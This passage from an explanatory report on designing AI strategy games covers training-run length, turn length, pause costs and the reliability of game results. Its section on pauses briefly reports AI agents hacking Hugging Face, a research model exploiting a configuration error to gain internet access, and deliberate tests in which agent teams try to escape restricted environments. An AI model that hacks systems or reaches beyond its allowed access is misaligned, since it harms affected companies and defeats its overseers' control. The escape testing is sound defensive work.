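| Month 18 | 6 months | 31.2 |
| Month 21 | 3 months | 20.5 |

A lab that starts training at once achieves a third less than it could have. A run of any length between 8 and 14 months comes within 5% of the best result, so a game with six-month turns can limit runs to whole turns with very little loss.

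Real developers often have no fixed deadline. But Sevilla and colleagues argue that many labs start runs at different times, so the most heavily trained new model in any quarter will come from the lab whose run was closest to the best length.

### Which kinds of growth count

The best length for a training run depends heavily on what improves while the developer waits to start. If only hardware improves, Sevilla and colleagues get a best length of 3.6 years. If methods improve too, it falls to 1.2 years. If budgets also grow, it falls to 6.5 months, because a developer who expects more money next year has another reason to wait.

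Epoch AI later updated the estimate, assuming that methods improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold. Together, these rates give about fourfold yearly growth and a best run length of 8.6 months, with a 90% range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Methods contribute more of this growth than hardware, but their rate is less certain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given result halves: 6, 7½ and 8 months. Without hardware improvement, these rates would make the best run 9 to 12 months long.

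A player who already owns chips doesn't get better hardware by waiting, so the only reason to delay a run is that training methods improve. Sevilla and colleagues point out that renters do best by waiting as long as possible and then training briefly on a huge number of chips. Real clusters limit this strategy because chips working on the same run have to exchange more data as their number grows. A game that allows renting needs a similar limit, such as a maximum number of chips per run.

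### Upgrading a run midway

Developers can save a training run, install new chips and continue. Epoch AI left growing budgets out of its update because it believes developers can do this with some engineering effort. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case to their report in which new chips can join a run but the methods stay fixed. In that case, the best run length rises from 6.5 to 10.2 months.

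The baseline player from the supply example shows why. It has 100, 135, 168 and 200 units of compute in turns 1 to 4. Suppose each turn lasts six months, training methods become three times as effective every year, and the player wants the best model it can get by the end of turn 4. One unit of compute running for one turn with turn 1 methods counts as 1 unit of work.

| Run starts in | Chips and methods fixed | New chips join, methods fixed | New chips and methods both join |
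|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | 400 | 603 | 1,877 |
| Turn 2 | 701 | 871 | 1,777 |
| Turn 3 | 1,008 | 1,104 | 1,543 |
| Turn 4 | 1,039 | 1,039 | 1,039 |

If a run's chips and methods are fixed when it starts, a one-turn run in turn 4 is narrowly the best choice. If new chips can be added during the run, a two-turn run is better. If new methods can be added too, starting immediately is best, so the player no longer has to decide when to start.

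People disagree about how far methods can change during a run. A reader commenting on *The longest training run* argues that developers routinely save their runs and can resume them with improved learning methods. But a new model design may force them to start again. Suppose a player has completed a fraction *f* of a fixed run when a method *m* times as effective appears. Restarting is better if m × (1 − f) exceeds 1. A method that is twice as effective justifies a restart during the first half of the run, while a 30% improvement does so only during the first 23%.

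Hardware upgrades can also take time. Members of EleutherAI, an open AI research community, claimed that OpenAI lengthened GPT-4's training by changing the hardware partway through. A designer could make each upgrade take part of a player's turn.

### How long real runs last

*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* tested the rule against 95 past runs. The longest lasted six months, which is consistent with most of Epoch AI's limits, but developers didn't seem to choose run lengths the way the rule describes. The average run used a type of chip that was about two and a half years old. In the paper, EleutherAI members said they and other researchers found progress too hard to predict to plan around.

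The post also gives two reasons why waiting is less useful than the formula suggests. New chips arrive in jumps, roughly every one to two years, so a developer who waits an extra month usually gets the same hardware. Developers can also use their chips for something else after a run, so buying them shortly before the deadline wastes much less money than it does in the model.

Jumps in chip performance are easy to put in a game. If a run has to finish in four turns and a new chip arrives in two, waiting is worthwhile only if the new chip is more than twice as good as the old one. Players can weigh waiting against starting now if they know the release date, but otherwise they may have to gamble on it.

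In a comment on the post, Epoch AI agreed that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. It still expects a limit of about a year on training runs to roughly hold, as long as hardware and methods keep improving at recent rates.

Recent large runs have been much shorter than that, taking up to 90 days according to Epoch AI's comment. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, the model in the earlier *Power Budget* example, on about 16,000 chips for about two months, according to Longterm Wiki. The operation count in that example gives a similar length of 69 days, at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip.

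Epoch AI found, based on 38 models, that training time for leading language models had grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. At that rate it would reach the limit of about nine months in May 2027, with a 90% range of August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. In a game that starts in 2027, players may therefore need more chips to keep training compute growing at the same pace, because they can no longer lengthen their runs.

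These figures are weak evidence about the newest models. Many researchers contacted for the 95-run study replied that they couldn't reveal how they chose run lengths. The figures also cover only a model's main training run, and developers do a lot of training afterwards. This includes reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results, making the successful behavior more likely. OpenAI had a "largest planned frontier RL run" in August 2026 but disclosed neither the number of chips nor the length. A designer therefore has little evidence for how many chips this stage should occupy or for how long, and could treat it as a separate run that starts when the main one ends.

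### Rules for a run of several turns

A training run that lasts several turns limits a player's ability to react. Suppose a lab with 100 units of compute commits 60 to a three-turn run, and a crisis in the second turn requires 50 for safety tests. The lab has only 40 units outside the run. It can stop the run, ask a rival for help, or use all 40, including any that serve customers, and still fall short.

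The player could record the run on a card that shows its first turn, its length, the compute committed and the methods available at the start. The compute stays on the card until the run ends or the player stops it.

The option to stop early can make a risky run worthwhile. Suppose a run uses 50 points' worth of compute per turn for three turns and has a 50% chance of producing a model worth 300 points. If the player can't stop, the average gain is zero, because the compute and the expected reward are both worth 150 points. Now suppose the facilitator gives the player a forecast after the first turn, and the forecast is right 80% of the time. The player continues after a good forecast but stops after a bad one, because a 20% chance of success is worth only 60 points and finishing the run would use another 100. The average gain is now 20 points.

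A player who stops a training run early doesn't have to lose all its progress. If capability rises one step each time training compute doubles, a run stopped after two of its three turns falls about 0.6 of a step short. A player who hears that a rival is about to release a model might gladly accept that shortfall.

But rivals shouldn't see the result until the run ends or the player announces it. Long runs are harder to keep secret. If a rival's spies have a 30% chance of discovering a run each turn, a one-turn run stays secret 70% of the time and a three-turn run only 34%. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* notes that periodic data center inspections could also miss a short run. If inspectors visit every six months, a two-month run that starts at a random time has a one-in-three chance of being under way during a visit, while a six-month run can't avoid one.

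Hardware failures can make the finish date less certain. Sevilla and colleagues cite Meta's log for an earlier model, OPT. According to the log, engineers training on 128 machines couldn't go more than one or two days without a failure that needed manual repair.

Two existing games, Intelligence Rising and Contrary Sim, resolve research within one turn, so a team whose project fails loses only that turn's effort. This can be realistic when turns are long. A 90-day training run fits inside a six-month turn, so a designer who uses turns of that length may not need runs that span several turns.

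### How long should a turn be?

The early free role-plays that Avin and colleagues describe had four to eight turns of one or two years each. In a two-year turn, a lab could complete eight three-month training runs in a row, with no chance for rivals to respond between them.

Suppose the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months. The table shows how much this changes within a turn, and how many turns a nine-month run would take:

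| Turn length | Growth in task length per turn | Turns for a nine-month run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 3 |
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 1.5 |
| 1 year | 8-fold | 0.75 |
| 2 years | 64-fold | 0.375 |

If the length of task AI can handle doubles every four months, an AI limited to one-hour tasks at the start of a two-year turn can handle 64-hour tasks by the end. Players would set policies for one-hour AI and couldn't revise them until they had 64-hour AI. With six-month turns, the limit would grow only to 2.8 hours between decisions, which leaves players time to notice the trend and argue about it. Task length isn't the same as effective compute, so the four-month doubling time shouldn't be used in the 1/g rule.

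Contrary Research's timeline has six rounds of six months each, but the game's dates cover only two years. If AI's task length doubles every four months, it would grow 512-fold over the six rounds but only 64-fold over the two years. Four-month rounds would fit the dates and give exactly one doubling per round.

Long turns also produce more ties. Suppose two labs reach the same milestone five months apart, and the turns begin at a random point in the calendar. The labs finish in the same turn 79% of the time if turns last two years, but only 17% of the time if turns last six months. Long turns could partly explain why Intelligence Rising often ends in a tie, an outcome Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe as "winners take all rather than winner takes all".

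A game with shorter turns takes longer to play. If each turn takes half an hour, four years of game time take one hour with two-year turns and eight hours with three-month turns. Turns of three or four months suit a game about one or two generations of models. Longer turns suit a game about a decade of politics, as long as its designers accept that players will see only the results of training runs.

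### What a pause costs

Designers can model pauses on OpenAI's from 2026. In July, its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In early August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out a critical level of hacking ability in an unreleased model, Astra, and slowed work on it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this could delay any release.

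On August 18, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in RL training on its latest models intended for release (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). It kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer while it continued smaller runs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the large run on August 28 but was still holding back some small experimental runs.

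Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Alex Heath of TIME that the company had moved a significant amount of compute and many researchers to alignment research and monitoring as part of the slowdown, The Deep View reported. The company also moved safety work to its new, more secure systems before other work.

In an invented example, a lab has 100 units of compute and uses 40 of them for an RL run that should take 13 weeks, the length of one turn. The lab pauses the run for two weeks:

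| Cost | What happens | Effect on the turn's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Idle chips | All 40 units stand idle for two weeks | 6.2 units lost |
| Reassigned chips | 30 units move to safety research and 10 stand idle | 4.6 units gained for safety, 1.5 lost |
| Lost time | The run ends two weeks late | The new model arrives in the next turn |

Idle chips are probably the smallest problem. At the earlier illustrative price of $60,000 per working chip, leaving 100,000 chips idle for two weeks costs about $46 million if the chips last five years. Independent experts estimated that OpenAI had spent $4 million to $15 million on compute just to investigate the hack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

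Lost time is harder to score because counting in whole turns exaggerates short delays. In the example, a two-week pause pushes the result into the next turn, which delays it by three months. A designer can avoid this by tracking progress in weeks, or by giving a two-week pause a 2-in-13 chance of delaying the result by a turn, which makes the average delay two weeks.

The value of that time depends on what rivals do. If they keep training and the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, their models' task length grows about 8% in two weeks. If everyone pauses together, no lab falls behind, though all still pay for idle chips. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for tools to coordinate this kind of pacing across labs and countries. But Anthropic said that same month that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own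 report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

A pause can also waste less work before a run than during it, because a run that starts late can use newer methods. Suppose effective compute triples every year and the deadline is fixed. A run of the best length, about 11 months, loses only 0.1% of its total work by starting two weeks late, but 4% if it is interrupted for two weeks. The advantage is much smaller for a three-month run, which loses 12% by starting late and 15% if interrupted. OpenAI first described its largest RL run as planned and later said it had "restarted" it, so it is unclear whether the pause came before or during the run.

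The new safeguards may delay the lab more than the pause. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers, which is the compute used to run the model while it attempts tasks. If inference makes up three-quarters of the compute in the example RL run, monitoring adds 15% to the whole run. Without extra chips, the 13-week run takes 15 weeks. The lab loses another two weeks, and will lose two more on each similar run after that.

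OpenAI paused training a second time in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a game, a player could use the paused run's chips for this kind of test to lower the chance of another incident, which would stay the same if the chips sat idle.

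## How far can the results of such games be trusted?

A game can teach its players, uncover overlooked possibilities, or estimate what would happen under particular conditions. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, similarly distinguish between games for education, exploratory games about new problems, and games that researchers run many times to draw general conclusions. A session that works well for teaching may be useless for estimation.

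### What each use requires

A teaching game needs evidence that players learned something true. Designers could test players before and after a session, and compare them with people who spent the same four hours reading. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that Intelligence Rising can change players' beliefs about AI considerably and that many players became humbler about strategic planning, but they based this on facilitators' impressions from talking to players during and just after games. In 2025 they said separate research using surveys and interviews was under way.

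One session can be enough to find possibilities, because a surprising move is worth considering even if nobody repeats it. Somebody then has to check outside the game that the move is possible. RAND, for example, describes Tsunami as a way to explore the uncertainties AGI might bring. Shell famously used scenario planning, a related method without competing players, to outperform its rivals in the 1973 oil crisis, but one success doesn't show how often such exercises help.

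Games also miss some possibilities. Intelligence Rising focuses on large companies and treats start-ups as outside shocks, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that start-ups led much of the real innovation. Players tended to reject a scenario in which one company became rich enough to control the future. If a possibility never came up in 43 games, that is weak evidence against it.

Game results need the most support when they are used to estimate how likely something is in reality. The rules have to match the world, the players have to decide roughly as real leaders would, and researchers need enough sessions to separate a pattern from luck. Compute was the leading factor in China's actions toward Taiwan in about a third of recent Intelligence Rising games, but this doesn't mean the real chance of that is one in three.

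### Assumptions that return as findings

If a game's designer makes research speed proportional to compute, taking half a player's chips halves that player's research. This result follows from the designer's rule, though players may conclude from it that chip controls are decisive.

Formal models have the same problem. Like Gan's model, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute. It also assumes that when AI improves from automating coding to outperforming top experts, research with the same compute becomes ten times as fast. *GATE* links the amount of work AI can automate to effective compute. These are reasonable starting points, but a model's results can't serve as evidence for its own assumptions.

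The exponent on compute makes a large difference. In the earlier export-control example, the control left a country with 17% less compute after four turns. This table shows how much that would slow its research, and what losing half its compute would do:

| Research speed grows with | 17% less compute | 50% less compute |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 17% slower | 50% slower |
| The square root of compute | 9% slower | 29% slower |
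| The fifth root of compute | 4% slower | 13% slower |

Some findings from Intelligence Rising also follow partly from its rules. Every second turn, the American government faces an election that a die roll helps decide. The facilitators report that elections disrupt American strategy and that China behaves more consistently, but a team with regular elections is likely to look less consistent than one without them.

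The designers also made AI progress faster than their own median forecasts, partly to make players take rapid change seriously. Governments had two policy actions per turn and struggled to keep up, and slow policy became one of the recurring patterns. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say the faster pace proved surprisingly accurate, which supports the designers' choice of pace, but players had no part in that choice.

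Even the finding that supply disruptions slow AI without stopping it depends on the facilitators' choices. They decided how far a blockade reduced each team's research capacity, and they assumed that TSMC would be making chips in Arizona by 2026 or 2027. They warned that if production there were delayed until 2028, a real disruption could do more damage than the ones in their games.

Designers can answer this objection by stating their assumptions and testing which results hold when those assumptions change. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) labels each assumption in its simulation as calibrated to data, anchored to it or stipulated. The simulated AI companies compete for customers and funding while benchmarks, or standard tests, rank their models. The researchers studied how keeping test questions secret changes the gap between a company's scores and its customers'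 satisfaction.

They also checked whether running the simulation added anything to its starting assumptions. A calculation based on the companies' starting capabilities predicted the wrong direction of change for 3 of 13 benchmarks, because the companies' later investments also affected the results. A game designer can make a similar check by writing down what the rules imply before play, then looking for results that differ.

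### Compute or ideas?

The dispute about chip controls depends partly on whether researchers need a lot of compute to discover better methods. A shortage of chips slows them only a little if they can replace experiments with careful thought, but if every idea needs a large test, extra researchers will have to wait for the same machines.

Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's spending suggests that experiments matter, because a company wouldn't put most of its research compute into experiments and other development work unless it expected useful results. But the estimate doesn't show how much less progress OpenAI would have made with half the compute, since it would presumably have cut the least promising experiments first.

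By contrast, the comparison with China suggests that compute may matter less than a square-root relationship implies. 80,000 Hours reports that the US has 16 times as much compute as China. If research speed grew with the square root of compute and nothing else differed, Chinese research would move at a quarter of American speed and fall nine months further behind every year, but the best Chinese models are only about six months behind in total.

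This doesn't prove that compute matters little, because Chinese labs can use published research, rented chips and distillation. American compute is also divided among several companies and serves many more customers, so the gap between individual research teams may be much smaller than 16 to 1. Neither comparison isolates the effect of compute on the discovery of new methods. A designer should therefore try more than one exponent, especially if the game is about whether to restrict chips.

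### Exact numbers and vague ones

Detailed resource accounts can make a guess look like a measurement. Suppose a player starts with 100 units of compute, and the designer thinks it will grow by 20% to 40% a turn. After six turns the player could have anywhere from 299 to 753 units. A spreadsheet that assumes 30% growth shows 483, and players may argue over a difference of three units while ignoring that the possible totals span more than 400.

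*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models agreements to restrain AI. In one exercise it uses a simulated reduction in risk and describes the result as showing "the size of the effect, not an estimate". It treats the growth of compute as given, so it can't show how an agreement would change investment in chips.

A game can offer precise options but rate their effects only roughly. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) simulates a crisis between the United States, China and Taiwan in which the American player can cut chip technology exports by 10%, 50% or 100%. An instructor rated the severity of these cuts as medium, medium to high, and high. The second cut is five times the first but is rated only one step more severe, and a player who wants a 25% cut can't choose it.

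Abstract budgets avoid this but give the facilitator more power. If a team loses half its chips, one facilitator may reduce its research capacity from 6 to 5 and another to 3, as in the earlier example. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report small differences between facilitators, including in how they decided whether an advanced AI was safe. Two facilitators could judge the same moves separately before a session, then compare their answers and write down a common rule. If they can't agree, the game's result is probably uncertain by about as much as their answers differ.

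### Playing the rules instead of the role

Players may also do whatever scores points, even if the person they represent never would. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that some teams that championed AI safety in Intelligence Rising may have been making a "cynical play" for soft power, which would look the same in the records as sincere support.

Players may make a move because the game rewards it. This can be realistic, since real companies also respond to incentives and sometimes promote safety for their reputation, but it is a flaw when the reward exists only in the game. A facilitator can ask players privately why they made a move, or change the scoring and see whether they still make it.

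Players can also sincerely try to play a role and still get it wrong. The mostly Western players were less comfortable playing China than playing Western governments or companies, and the facilitators couldn't tell whether the more confident performances were more accurate. Even Americans found it hard to switch between playing presidents from different parties. A finding that China is careful about safety may therefore reflect how people in London or California imagine China.

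### The limits of the Intelligence Rising study

Most of the lessons come from the memories of the three facilitators, who also designed the game and helped write the study. They acknowledge that they may have steered the game's stories in particular directions. Clients also paid for some of the games, though roughly half were unpaid.

The facilitators' reports cover only 17 of the 43 games. Suppose 12 of those 17, or 71%, showed a certain behavior. If nobody knew what happened in the other 26, the true share across all 43 could be anywhere from 28% to 88%. The real uncertainty is smaller because the facilitators remember some of the other games, though they may remember the dramatic ones best.

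The method included some protection against groupthink. The specialist who led the process had not facilitated any games, and each facilitator listed lessons separately before the three of them grouped the answers. However, the facilitators had been exchanging lessons throughout the four years, so a pattern reported by all three was weaker evidence than the same pattern reported by three people who had never met.

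Most participants came from circles concerned with AI, often through word of mouth. At least 39 games included someone who worked in AI development or governance or was training to, and 21 took place in the United Kingdom. Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that this expertise made the players' actions more realistic. It probably did for technical choices, but people who already fear an AI race may be quicker to start one in a game. Only two sessions were for insurance companies, far too few to show whether outsiders play differently.

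Independent observers could make the results more trustworthy by recording every session and counting specific behaviors without knowing which theory the researchers favor. Other teams could also run the game, and the facilitators recommend comparing lessons across teams and parts of the world.

### Changing one thing at a time

An experiment that War on the Rocks described in September 2026 shows how much a single rule can matter. AI systems played two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a border crisis. When the players set their own goals, they avoided war, though they staged nuclear demonstrations. The experimenters then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again backed down.

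In the third version, the experimenters told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the crisis turned nuclear. They suggest that the objective drives escalation more than any aggressive tendency in the AI. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), an earlier study by Kenneth Payne, found tactical nuclear use in 95% of its simulated games. Payne's games also gave players a menu of moves, while the new experiment let them write their own, so either difference could explain why the results differ.

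Separating such explanations requires changing one feature at a time. For example, if Red kept its new weapons in the third version, the objective might cause escalation only in combination with them. A fourth version with the objective but without the new weapons would help settle this.

The experimenters ran each version only a few times and say that so few runs can't distinguish between the explanations. Even if a version led to nuclear use in 63% of runs on average, three runs would all pass without it 5% of the time. For 30 runs, the corresponding rate is 10%.

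Running a game more times doesn't remove a bias that affects every run. War on the Rocks compares repeating one AI model to weighing a steak again and again with the butcher's thumb on the scale. The average becomes more precise but stays wrong. Researchers have to compare different models and check the results against outside evidence.

### Races between AI agents

AI players make large experiments practical. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) covers 3,604 AI-played games about a dispute over Greenland, but doesn't compare them with the same game played by people. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) varies the number of players, the time horizon and communication one at a time, and doesn't claim that its agents behave like human leaders.

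Panda and Reddie argue that such games provide evidence about language models, not about people. The experimenters in War on the Rocks largely agree, but think AI is worth studying in its own right because it will increasingly help people make strategic decisions. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, adds that when a language model both plays and judges, its words determine both what a player attempts and what happens when the player attempts it. He would use open-ended AI war games to test the AI, but would keep the games out of policy decisions unless an auditable safety case supports their use.

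One simple AI race game has results from both human and AI players. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online to play rival companies. In each round, safe development moved a company one step forward, while unsafe development moved it 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The company in front won 100 points, but its chance of losing everything rose with its share of unsafe choices. The experimenters varied only the maximum chance of this loss, which was 10%, 60% or 90%.

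The experimenters compared 60% with 90%, as planned, and found no significant difference in how often people chose unsafe development. Later analysis suggested that people tended to copy their opponent's last unsafe move and took more risks when they were behind. Because the experimenters looked for these patterns after seeing the main result, another experiment needs to confirm them.

A calculation helps explain the result. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the average length, and both players make the same choice every time:

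| Maximum risk | Rival always safe: safe play earns | Rival always safe: unsafe play earns | Rival always unsafe: safe play earns | Rival always unsafe: unsafe play earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

Matching the rival is the better choice whether the risk is 60% or 90%, so raising the risk changes the payoffs but not the best reply. This is only a partial explanation, because the experimenters' own model, which includes players who copy their rivals, can favor much safer play at 90% than at 60%.

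In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time, while the models' averages ranged from 17% to 83%. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54%, but about half of its games didn't fit any of the common patterns of play, so a model can have a similar average to people and still behave very differently.

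The researchers also tested whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Newer and larger models may do better, but a game with compute, debts and deliveries gives them much more to track. Researchers should test whether an AI player can track the state of the game before interpreting its choices as strategy.

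Pham and colleagues varied the risk, the players' personas and the number of companies, but not the companies' compute. The simulation by Dave and colleagues is closer to a resource game. Its six companies divide a budget among research, safety and products each month, and four kinds of funders decide how much money each company gets. The researchers ran 50 repeats per condition with simple decision rules and 10 with AI decision-makers. They varied how secret the benchmarks were, but the same simulation could vary the funders' money instead.

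### A feasible test of one resource

Researchers could use the earlier two-lab game to test how compute affects safety decisions. They would randomly assign pairs to two groups, giving each lab 10 units of compute in one group and 20 in the other, and keep everything else the same. They would not tell the pairs which turn is the last.

In equilibrium, each lab with 10 units puts 4 into safety, or 40%. With 20 units, the condition becomes *s*(*s* + 2) = 4(20 − *s*), which gives about 6.4 units, or 32%. The prediction to test is therefore that doubling everyone's compute increases the amount of safety work but reduces its share. Researchers should say in advance that they will compare the shares, and should treat each pair of players as one observation because the two influence each other.

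If the average share varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, about 55 pairs in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the predicted difference at the usual 5% significance level. Recruiting these 110 pairs, or 220 people, is realistic for a short online game, since Fernández Domingos and Han analyzed 172 pairs. Running 110 four-hour Intelligence Rising sessions would take 440 hours, more than twice the playing time of all 43 games in the study.

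The researchers could then repeat the test with a different safety formula to see whether the players' response depends on the formula. They could also run it with several AI models and compare the models' choices with those of human players. To apply the result to real companies, they would still need to know how companies' safety shares change as their compute grows.
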